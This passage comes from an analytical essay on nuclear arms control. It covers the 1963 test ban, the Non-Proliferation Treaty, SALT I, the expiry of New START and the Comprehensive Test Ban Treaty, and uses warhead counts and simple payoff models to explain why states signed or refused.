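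In the short run, the treaty cost the United States money. For fiscal year 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission raised the operating budget of its weapons programme by 14 percent, from $688 million to $783 million, mainly to pay for more underground tests and to stay ready to resume atmospheric ones. In the leader's test set out earlier, the saving M was negative, so the American case for signing had to rest on relative strength and reduced dangers.

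### Testing after the treaty

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout, but they kept testing underground. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) gives totals of 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests. Roughly 470 of these took place before the treaty and some 1,200, more than two-thirds, after it.

Underground tests proved more useful than many people had expected. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the tests held since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. He also said the tests had provided fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were during launch and re-entry. The Americans therefore kept improving their weapons through underground testing, which the treaty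 still allowed. It is hard to say how much of their remaining lead they owed to the ban, because the same sources do not show what either side would have learned from another decade of atmospheric tests.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, argued that this Threshold Test Ban Treaty would freeze a Soviet advantage in large warheads, and that nobody could be sure of a violation because instruments might read a 150-kiloton test as 300 kilotons. The United States insisted on stronger verification, and the Senate approved the treaty only in 1990, by 98 to 0.

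### China and France

Kennedy also wanted to hinder states that were not yet nuclear powers, above all China. In March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His advisers hoped that a treaty with Moscow would press China to stop its nuclear weapons program, or at least isolate it. They considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China went ahead.

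Some of them had doubts. Ray Cline of the CIA had predicted in October 1962 that China would continue and that the Soviets lacked the leverage to dissuade it. A limited ban was also a weaker barrier than a total one, since a new nuclear power could in principle develop its weapons underground. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had made that objection in 1959.

At the Moscow talks in July 1963, Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, raised China's nuclear programme with Khrushchev. Khrushchev was unresponsive and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. But Khrushchev had his own quarrel with China, and Harriman thought he wanted to use the treaty to isolate it. China refused to sign. It exploded its first device on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980.

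Kennedy tried to win French agreement by writing to President Charles de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French tests in the atmosphere unnecessary. De Gaulle replied that no government would give such help without conditions on the use of the weapons, and that such conditions would be "incompatible with sovereignty". France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s.

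The treaty had more effect on West Germany, whose possible nuclear ambitions worried Moscow more than China's did. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer resented the lack of consultation, but his country depended on American protection. According to Cameron, Washington agreed to keep a sizeable force there more or less permanently. West Germany signed, and any move towards its own bomb would have put that protection at risk. Neither China nor France relied on the United States as much, so Kennedy had much less to offer them or withhold.

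## The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968: two classes of state

The test ban of 1963 made nuclear weapons harder to develop, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty went further by forbidding all but five of its members to own them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened it for signature on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. The United Nations now counts 191 parties to it.

### The bargain, article by article

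The five privileged states are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first tested a little over two years before that date. Since the date is fixed, no state can qualify by testing later. Changing it would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five.

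The treaty text, as UNODA publishes it, gives the two classes these duties:

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II: weapons | May keep theirs, but may not give any away or help states without them to make any | May not make, acquire or accept any |
| III: inspections | None | On all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III: nuclear exports to states without the weapon | Only under inspection | Only under inspection |
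| IV: civil nuclear energy | Right to use it, and a duty to help others if able | The same |
| VI: disarmament | Negotiate in good faith | The same |
| X: withdrawal | Three months' notice | The same |

The export rule also affects states outside the treaty, since members may sell them nuclear fuel or specialised equipment for peaceful use only if inspectors can track what is sold.

Article IV works partly against Article II. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a member may lawfully build such a plant if it accepts inspection. The treaty therefore bars a follower from having nuclear weapons but allows it to shorten the time it would need to make them. A member may then leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. It must explain these events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but Article X sets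 no penalty and does not require it to return what it acquired as a member.

Article VI has no deadline, target number or penalty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but its opinion was not binding.

### A freeze on membership, not on arsenals

The treaty does not limit how many warheads the five nuclear-weapon states may have. By common estimates they had nearly 40,000 in 1968, of which almost 30,000 were American and fewer than 10,000 Soviet. The world total peaked in 1986 at between 64,000 and 70,000. By then the United States had come down to about 23,000, while the Soviet Union had 40,000 or more. The treaty therefore did not preserve the American lead over the Soviet Union, which went from about a third of the American total to more than one and a half times as many warheads without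 breaking it.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads across nine nuclear-armed states in January 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. The United States and Russia held 90 percent of them. Most of the decline since 1986 came from the end of the Cold War and from cuts that Washington and Moscow made on their own or under separate agreements. The treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states remain free to reverse that decline. Arms Control Today's *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference* reports, for example, that France recently announced a larger arsenal, citing Russian aggression and doubts about American support for Europe.

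### Why two rivals worked together

Before they opposed the spread of nuclear technology, both superpowers helped to spread it for almost 20 years for political and strategic reasons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. In the late 1950s the United States also began to share some control of its nuclear weapons in Europe with its NATO allies. By 1960 a congressional committee had inspected the bases there and found that American control had become dangerously weak.

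China's nuclear test in October 1964 prompted President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. The committee reported in January 1965 that the spread of nuclear weapons would weaken American influence, even if friendly states acquired them. It reasoned that a superpower could no longer intervene as freely in a region where a local state could answer with a nuclear weapon, and that a small ally with its own bomb could drag its protector into a nuclear war. It urged Johnson to give the problem a much higher priority and to seek agreement with Moscow.

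*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) argues that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was a lasting aim of American policy, separate from containing communism and promoting open markets. In Gavin's account, the United States used treaties, alliances, sanctions and even preventive attack to slow the bomb's spread "to friend and foe alike", because it wanted both protection from nuclear attack and freedom of action. *Rethinking the Bomb* (Gavin, 2019) adds that the leading academic theory of nuclear weapons, which holds that the bomb makes its owners cautious and secure, fails to explain why the United States worked so hard to keep it from its own allies.

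*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the Soviet side as well. It combines two familiar accounts of the treaty, one as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly and the other as a cartel run by the superpowers. In Maddux and Macdonald's summary (*Article Review Forum 68*, 2017), most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers, but a few wanted the bomb anyway and could have undermined the arrangement for the rest. The superpowers colluded to stop those few, both to share the burden and to keep either one from exploiting the other's efforts.

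The cartel needs the bargain because even two cooperating superpowers can coerce only a few determined states. Suppose that coercing one such state takes 4 units of effort, and that keeping it without nuclear weapons is worth 3 units to each superpower. Neither will coerce it alone, but if they split the effort, each contributes 2 units and gains a net 1. A superpower that acted alone might also drive an angry ally towards its rival. Coercing five such states would take 20 units in all, and coercing fifty would take 200.

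Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned this from France and China, which both became harder to manage as allies around the time they acquired the bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian whose review appears in the same forum, doubts that these quarrels were the main cause. He argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory changed Washington's priorities. Sharing nuclear weapons had strengthened the United States' alliance at little risk while the country was safe from attack, but once it was vulnerable, any shared weapon could start a war that would reach American cities.

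The two explanations overlap, since a reckless ally is more dangerous to a superpower that is vulnerable to attack by its rival. Nuti's account fits the timing better, because the United States had not turned against nuclear sharing when Britain got the bomb in 1952. He also stresses that Soviet leaders worried more about Germany than about China, and the record of the negotiations largely supports this.

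### The German question

In the early 1960s the United States promoted a Multilateral Force, in which crews from several NATO countries would have operated ships carrying American nuclear missiles. The Americans hoped that a share in the force would satisfy the West Germans, but the Soviets saw it as a first step towards a West German bomb.

The two governments resolved this between 1964 and 1966 with an agreement that left NATO's existing arrangements in place and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the agreement as often overlooked and says it opened the way to the treaty. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), the Americans had to bargain with Moscow and their own allies at the same time, while the Soviets had much more freedom to set their position.

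Article I reflects the compromise. It forbids the five nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons", but allows them to station weapons abroad. American bombs could therefore stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. Russia has since accused NATO of breaking the treaty through such arrangements. Alberque (2017) replies that the superpowers wrote Articles I and II together so that these arrangements would be lawful. Article I's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons covers only help to states without them, so the United States remained free to help Britain.

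Cameron describes the superpowers as joint leaders who could agree at the expense of third countries. That description fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than it fits any of the other treaties.

### Why states without the weapon accepted inferiority

For many followers, the strongest reason to join was that the treaty also bound their neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring states are each considering building a bomb. A bomb adds 10 points to its owner's security and takes 8 from the neighbour's, and building it costs the equivalent of 5 points.

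| | Neighbour does not build | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| State does not build | 0 | –8 |
| State builds | +5 | –3 |

Each state is 5 points better off if it builds a bomb, whatever its neighbour does. But if both build, each ends up at –3 instead of 0. A treaty can keep both at 0 if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 5 points. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, the penalty itself must exceed 10 points. Many states were easier to satisfy than the two in this example because, for them, a bomb's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. They mainly needed to know that their neighbours would not build one.

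Alliances offered some followers a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on the United States to answer a nuclear attack, though Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum on Gavin's work, wonders how much the promise mattered compared with the American troops behind it. States outside an alliance received much less. On 19 June 1968 the Security Council adopted a resolution, with ten votes in favor and five abstentions, stating that the Council would have to act at once if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons. This assurance was weak because a permanent member could veto any action against itself.

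Followers also wanted reactors, fuel and training. Bell and colleagues (2023) write that the United States used its position in civil nuclear energy, along with its military and economic power, to change the incentives of states considering the bomb. They add that domestic political consensus made American commitments credible over the long term. The superpowers also bribed and threatened some of their own clients into signing.

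The value of the disarmament promise to the followers is less clear. H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Forum 8* casts doubt on whether either superpower took its obligations under Articles IV and VI very seriously. It also notes that two of the benefits on offer, nuclear protection and disarmament, were in conflict, because a state needs more nuclear weapons if it uses them to protect its allies. A Japanese government that wanted both from the United States could not fully have both.

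### India's charge of discrimination

India made the most persistent case against the treaty. It had asked for an agreement that would also limit the nuclear powers, and in 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities". Indian diplomats argued that the final text restricted only the states without nuclear weapons. It also rewarded states for having tested early, including China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962.

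Defenders of the treaty reply that it recorded an inequality that already existed. Five states had the bomb in 1968, and none of them was about to surrender it. Defenders argue that giving every state an equal right to build one would have produced more nuclear powers, and that smaller states would have suffered most. They also see the two classes as temporary, because Article VI obliges the five to work towards nuclear disarmament.

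That is a good answer for most countries but a poor one for India. A treaty keeps two neighbours without the bomb at 0 each instead of –3. But India's neighbour China already had the bomb and could lawfully keep it, so by the same figures India would be at –8 inside the treaty and –3 with its own weapon. Including Pakistan changes the calculation somewhat, because a treaty that bound both India and Pakistan might have spared India a second nuclear neighbour.

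In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Had India joined the treaty, Article II would have prohibited this, because it covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. The drafters had foreseen the argument for peaceful explosions, and Article V provided for the nuclear powers to carry them out for other members at low cost, but this service was never set up. India tested weapons openly in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Because the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only states that exploded a device before 1967, India could join today only by giving up its arsenal.

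### Who stayed out, who joined late and who left

When the General Assembly voted on the text in June 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, including France, India, Argentina and Brazil, according to the list that the IAEA printed with the treaty. All 25 except India later joined. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but never joined. The only other state outside the treaty is South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. South Africa also voted in favour, then built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. France and China did not join until 1992, so for more than 20 years two of the five privileged states had no obligations under the treaty.

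North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. It joined in 1985 and should have had an inspection agreement in force within 18 months, but it did not sign one until January 1992. After inspectors found signs that it had understated its plutonium, it gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, claiming that it needed to wait only one more day, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether it is still a member, so some counts give 190 parties.

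North Korea's course resembles the breakout that the theory predicts, in which a follower signs while vulnerable and leaves when its prospects improve. West Germany and Japan fit the theory less well. Both grew much richer after 1970 and could have built weapons within a few years, yet both stayed in the treaty. American protection was still valuable to them, and leaving would have put it at risk.

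More than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and nine have them today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. Coe and Vaynman find that the treaty and its enforcement slowed the spread. The size of the effect is uncertain, because many governments would have dropped expensive programmes for their own reasons. American pressure also had limits. Harold Brown, then Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for now.

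### The indefinite extension of 1995

The treaty first ran for 25 years, partly because American allies such as West Germany and Italy had resisted a permanent commitment. A majority of the parties could then extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the states without nuclear weapons some power over the five nuclear states, which stood to lose the most if the treaty lapsed.

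The non-nuclear states gave up this power on 11 May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the conference set disarmament goals and called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The most specific goal was to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996. A month before the extension, the Security Council had unanimously renewed its security assurances to the non-nuclear states.

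The exchange strongly favoured the leaders, who got a permanent promise from the followers in return for political commitments that nobody could enforce. A series of fixed extensions would have let the followers demand progress at each renewal. It would also have left every state unsure whether its neighbours would still be bound in a few years, and so more inclined to keep the ability to build a weapon.

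### The 2026 Review Conference and Article VI

The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. In 2026, after four weeks of negotiations in New York, they failed on 22 May to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the last draft forward because he saw no consensus. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

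Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes like the one over Iran. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), doubts that removing Iran from the agenda would have been enough to secure consensus, because other disputes were close to breaking out. Large arsenals do not by themselves prevent agreement. Chatham House notes that the 1985 conference reached consensus when arsenals were near their peak, because Washington and Moscow chose to cooperate.

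The dispute over Article VI sharpened in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026) argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligation. The five disagree about who should act first. The United States points to China's growing arsenal and wants talks among all five. China answers that the country with the largest arsenal has a "special and primary" responsibility and is trying to shift it onto others. China and Russia also blamed the United States for failing to negotiate a successor to New START.

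Kimball proposes that all five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at present numbers. This would preserve the American and Russian lead over China, which is still building launchers. On the bargaining account, China would therefore refuse unless it received something in return.

The five cooperated on one matter, removing language from the draft that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to treat discussions as urgent. Other states kept a passage supporting the test ban, over American objections. The five were divided on policing third countries, an issue on which the superpowers had once colluded. Russia pressed to remove a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, and it joined China and Iran in blocking even a procedural agreement on improving the review process. The next review conference is due in 2031.

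## SALT I in 1972: fewer missiles than the rival, but better ones

The United States stopped building missiles once it had roughly the 1,700 that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had forecast in 1963, but the Soviet Union kept building. When President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States and was still adding submarines. Of the treaties discussed here, SALT I comes closest to a leader bargaining while its rival overtakes it.

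### The numbers in the Interim Agreement

The five-year freeze covered launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based on land, and missile tubes on submarines. Neither side could start new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those it was already building. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these figures, from which the totals follow:

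| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The higher submarine limits made little difference to the totals, because each side had to retire an older launcher for every one it added. To reach its limit of 710, the United States would have had to give up 54 old ICBMs, as the Aerospace Corporation explains, so its total would have stayed at 1,710. The United States therefore accepted a total about 73 percent as large as the Soviet one.

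The Soviet government considered its larger number justified. In a statement printed with the *Interim Agreement*, the negotiator Vladimir Semenov counted the submarines of America's NATO allies along with its own, for a Western total of 50 submarines and 800 launchers. He added that even the agreed numbers only partly made up for the American advantage of submarine bases abroad. The American delegation rejected this reasoning twice.

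The limits on missile size were loose. Neither side could convert launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, or enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent, but the two delegations never agreed on what counted as heavy. The Americans also dropped their demand for a ban on mobile land-based missiles, which are hard to count from satellites. They only declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

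### What Washington expected without a freeze

*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which presents the American case for the agreement, puts Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The United States had no submarine-building programme to match this. It was fitting new missiles to its existing submarines, but even with maximum effort it could not have launched a new type of submarine before 1978 or 1979.

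Eighty Soviet submarines with 16 missiles each would have carried 1,280 missiles. If the Soviet Union had also kept its 1,618 ICBMs, it would have had 2,898 launchers in 1977, and the American total would have fallen from 73 to 59 percent of the Soviet total. The freeze would expire in October 1977, before the United States could have put a new submarine to sea, so it prevented almost nothing that the Americans could have built in time.

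The agreement's defenders made this forecast, and they had a reason to assume the fastest plausible Soviet programme. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* concede that the Soviets may not have intended to build more ICBMs. If so, the ICBM freeze gave the United States only certainty that they wouldn't, and the real gain was in submarines.

Money and politics made an American build-up unlikely. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 2021 for the American defence research institute CSBA that both SALT I agreements were largely due to the Vietnam War, which was consuming resources and attention. The relative strength the United States could expect without a treaty (R in the leader's test set out earlier) was low and falling.

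### From launchers to warheads

The agreement did not limit accuracy, bombers or multiple warheads, so a missile with several independently aimed warheads still counted as one launcher. The next table shows the missile force the United States was building through its conversion programme, which it completed later in the 1970s. It assumes a typical number of warheads for each type of missile. Some Polaris missiles carried three warheads, but these landed around a single target, so the table counts them as one.

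| American missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II (land) | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Minuteman II (land) | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

The Soviet Union had no missiles of this kind in 1972, so each of its 2,358 launchers could deliver only one separately aimed warhead. Counting only missiles, the United States would have about 3.1 such warheads for every Soviet one once it finished the conversion, despite having fewer launchers.

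Bombers widened the gap. The United States had about 450 long-range bombers and the Soviet Union about 140. If each American bomber carried four weapons and each Soviet bomber carried two, the totals would be 9,074 and 2,638. The actual lead in 1972 was smaller because the conversion was only partly complete. The Pentagon estimated the mid-1972 totals, including bombers, at about 5,700 and 2,500.

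These counts leave out accuracy, which matters greatly against a missile silo because only a very close explosion can destroy one. By the usual formula, halving a warhead's average miss distance does as much against a silo as making the explosion eight times as powerful. The more accurate American missiles could therefore use smaller warheads, which also made it possible to fit several on one missile.

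### The limits on missile defence

The other half of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptor launchers at each, according to *SALT Treaties*. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Even if each of the 200 interceptors originally allowed had destroyed a warhead, more than 2,100 of the 2,358 Soviet warheads would have got through.

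In SALT I, the United States limited a technology in which it expected to lead. The historian John D. Maurer (not the John H. Maurer who wrote on the Washington conference) traces the decision in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of 12 sites. Its first phase survived in the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie.

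By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites. They then began to favour a strict limit, which would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also wanted very low limits, because they thought missile defences were destabilising. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed one or two sites per side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

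Laird and Packard's next moves are good evidence of their motives. When senators seemed likely to fund more sites to protect missile silos, the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. The delegation later lowered this to two for one. The department then proposed allowing the United States thousands of short-range interceptors beside its silos while limiting the Soviets to their single site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality. The Defense Department's position had changed with its forecast of what Congress would fund, as the theory of a leader with an unwilling legislature predicts.

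The pessimistic forecast later proved correct. The United States finished one missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down.

The treaty also allowed for a later change of policy. It permitted research on new kinds of missile defence and some testing, and American officials who wanted to keep their options open insisted on a withdrawal clause. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, warned that the United States might withdraw if the two sides had not agreed on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They signed SALT II only in 1979, and the Senate never approved it, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until June 2002, when it left to build a defence against smaller powers such as North Korea.

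### Slowing the rival while competing in quality

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer quotes a May 1969 memo in which Kissinger told Nixon that a freeze could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer's later book, *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), uses declassified American records to extend the argument to offensive missiles. He argues that Nixon and Kissinger used the talks to slow the Soviet build-up in numbers while the United States competed in quality, where its industry gave it an advantage.

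Brendan Green, a political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). He argues that the superpowers kept competing because American leaders did not believe the prospect of mutual destruction made the nuclear balance secure. Those leaders also doubted that American politics could sustain a long race to build more weapons, and arms control helped shift the competition towards technology.

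Laird's conduct after the signing supports this reading. He told Congress that he would support the agreements only if it funded new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. The Joint Chiefs had set similar conditions for supporting the test ban in 1963.

Another reading is that SALT I was meant to make the nuclear balance more stable. According to Cameron, Thomas Schelling thought the agreements matched his own idea of arms control, because roughly equal missile forces made it very hard to destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike, and the ABM Treaty left both countries open to retaliation. Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers held much the same view, and it explains the ABM Treaty well.

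Stability explains the Interim Agreement less well, because accurate missiles with several warheads are about the worst weapons for stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires all its missiles can destroy only 500 silos. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Both sides would then have reason to fire first in a crisis. A government that mainly wanted to prevent this would have tried hard to limit multiple warheads.

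According to Cameron, Washington also kept improving its weapons because American presidents had promised to use nuclear weapons to defend their allies, and better weapons made that promise more believable to nervous governments in Europe and sceptics at home. This is compatible with Maurer's argument, since an advantage over the Soviets served both purposes.

### The decision not to ban multiple warheads

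The United States began flight tests of multiple warheads in 1968 and first deployed them, on Minuteman III missiles, in June 1970. The SALT talks opened in November 1969, so negotiators had only about seven months to stop them before either side deployed them.

In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of multiple warheads but not their production, and they demanded inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. Each offer favored the side that made it. The Soviets had not yet tested such a system, so a ban on testing would have preserved the American lead, while continued testing would have let the Soviets catch up. The Soviets were bound to refuse inspectors, as they had in the test-ban talks, and neither side pressed for a compromise.

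The demand for inspections had some basis, because satellites cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. But each side could watch the other's flight tests from outside its territory, and few commanders would rely on an untested system. A test ban agreed early enough could probably have worked without inspectors, so Washington's attachment to its lead seems to explain the failure better than problems with verification do.

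The United States had designed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the ABM Treaty then removed most of that need.

The American lead did not last, because the Soviet Union tested multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. If missiles on both sides carried the planned American average of 4.25 warheads, the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 missile warheads and the United States 7,274. The American total would then be 73 percent of the Soviet one, the same ratio as in launchers, which the United States had accepted because it was ahead in warheads.

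The Soviets also had about 300 heavy missiles and developed a version that could carry up to ten warheads. Those missiles alone could carry about 3,000 warheads, nearly three for each of the 1,054 American silos. By the late 1970s American officials worried about a Soviet first strike that multiple warheads had made possible. Kissinger had already said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what would happen when both sides had multiple warheads.

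It is less clear that the United States would have done better with a ban. It would have kept 1,710 single-warhead missiles against the Soviet Union's 2,358, plus its lead in bombers, and might have faced a Soviet breakout. Without the ban, it had far more warheads than the Soviet Union for several years, but found it hard to turn that lead into a lasting advantage.

### Senator Jackson and equal numbers

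Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, thought Nixon had conceded too much. He argued that the American lead in technology was temporary, while unequal numbers might become the starting point for a permanent treaty. He also pointed out that the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers learned to build them. In September 1972 the Senate adopted his amendment, by 56 votes to 35, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Congress then approved the Interim Agreement.

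Jackson was right about multiple warheads, but his demand would have been hard to meet in 1972. To make missile numbers equal, either the Soviets would have had to scrap 648 launchers or the United States would have had to build 648 more, and it had neither a programme to build them nor legislators willing to support one. A right to build up to the Soviet level would have been of little use during a five-year freeze.

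Equal limits became easier to agree on once the negotiators counted bombers. The United States then had about 2,160 missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union about 2,500. In 1974 the two sides agreed on a framework with an equal ceiling of 2,400, which would have required the Soviets to give up about 100 and left the Americans room for another 240. The framework also capped missiles with multiple warheads at 1,320, well above the 1,046 in the American programme.

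### The end of New START and China's refusal

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of its load, as CSBA notes, so each country's actual total could exceed 1,550.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow says it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, finds that no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations remain.

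UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for January 2026:

| | Warheads | Share of American total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,042 | 100% |
| Russia | 5,420 | 107% |
| China | 620 | 12% |

The American and Russian totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantling, so they overstate the gap in usable weapons.

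The United States wants any new agreement to include China. Kommersant attributes Washington's lack of interest in the Russian offer to unwillingness to limit the US arsenal while China's grows. A treaty with Russia alone would limit only one of Washington's two rivals, whose arsenals together are about 120 percent the size of its own. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that he would press for talks among all three countries.

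China calls the comparison unfair. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in October that Chinese forces were on an entirely different scale, and repeated Beijing's view that the duty to disarm falls mainly on the United States. She called the American demand unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic "at this stage", according to Vedomosti's *Китай счел нереалистичным требование США по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

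Both positions follow from the warhead counts. A freeze would hold China at an eighth of the American total, while an equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up 88 percent of its warheads. The Soviet Union also rejected President Lyndon Johnson's first proposal to limit missile defences in the 1960s, and signed SALT I only after it had passed the United States in launchers. China may be waiting to reach a similar position, though its government has not said how many warheads would be enough.

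Russia has changed its position on which countries should take part in arms talks. CSBA recounts that in 2013 Moscow would not discuss deeper cuts without China, Britain and France, but in 2020 Moscow called an American proposal to include China a "non-starter". Russia now says that future talks must take account of the British and French arsenals. France will no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

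On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three powers. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that Xi called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and proposed a crisis-communication mechanism, but that China still wanted large American and Russian cuts before accepting limits. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limit on any of the three arsenals and no date for negotiating one.

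## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: why the United States signed and the Senate refused

SALT I limited launchers, but both superpowers went on improving their warheads through underground tests. President Jimmy Carter came close to a total test ban in the late 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service, he pulled back when critics argued that the United States needed tests to keep its existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. President Bill Clinton heard much the same arguments in 1993 but pursued a ban anyway. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and the Senate rejected it three years later.

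### The law of 1992

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and extended the pause through 1986. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet military pressed Gorbachev to resume. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked, and public anger forced the test site to close. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another pause, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, asked the United States to join it.

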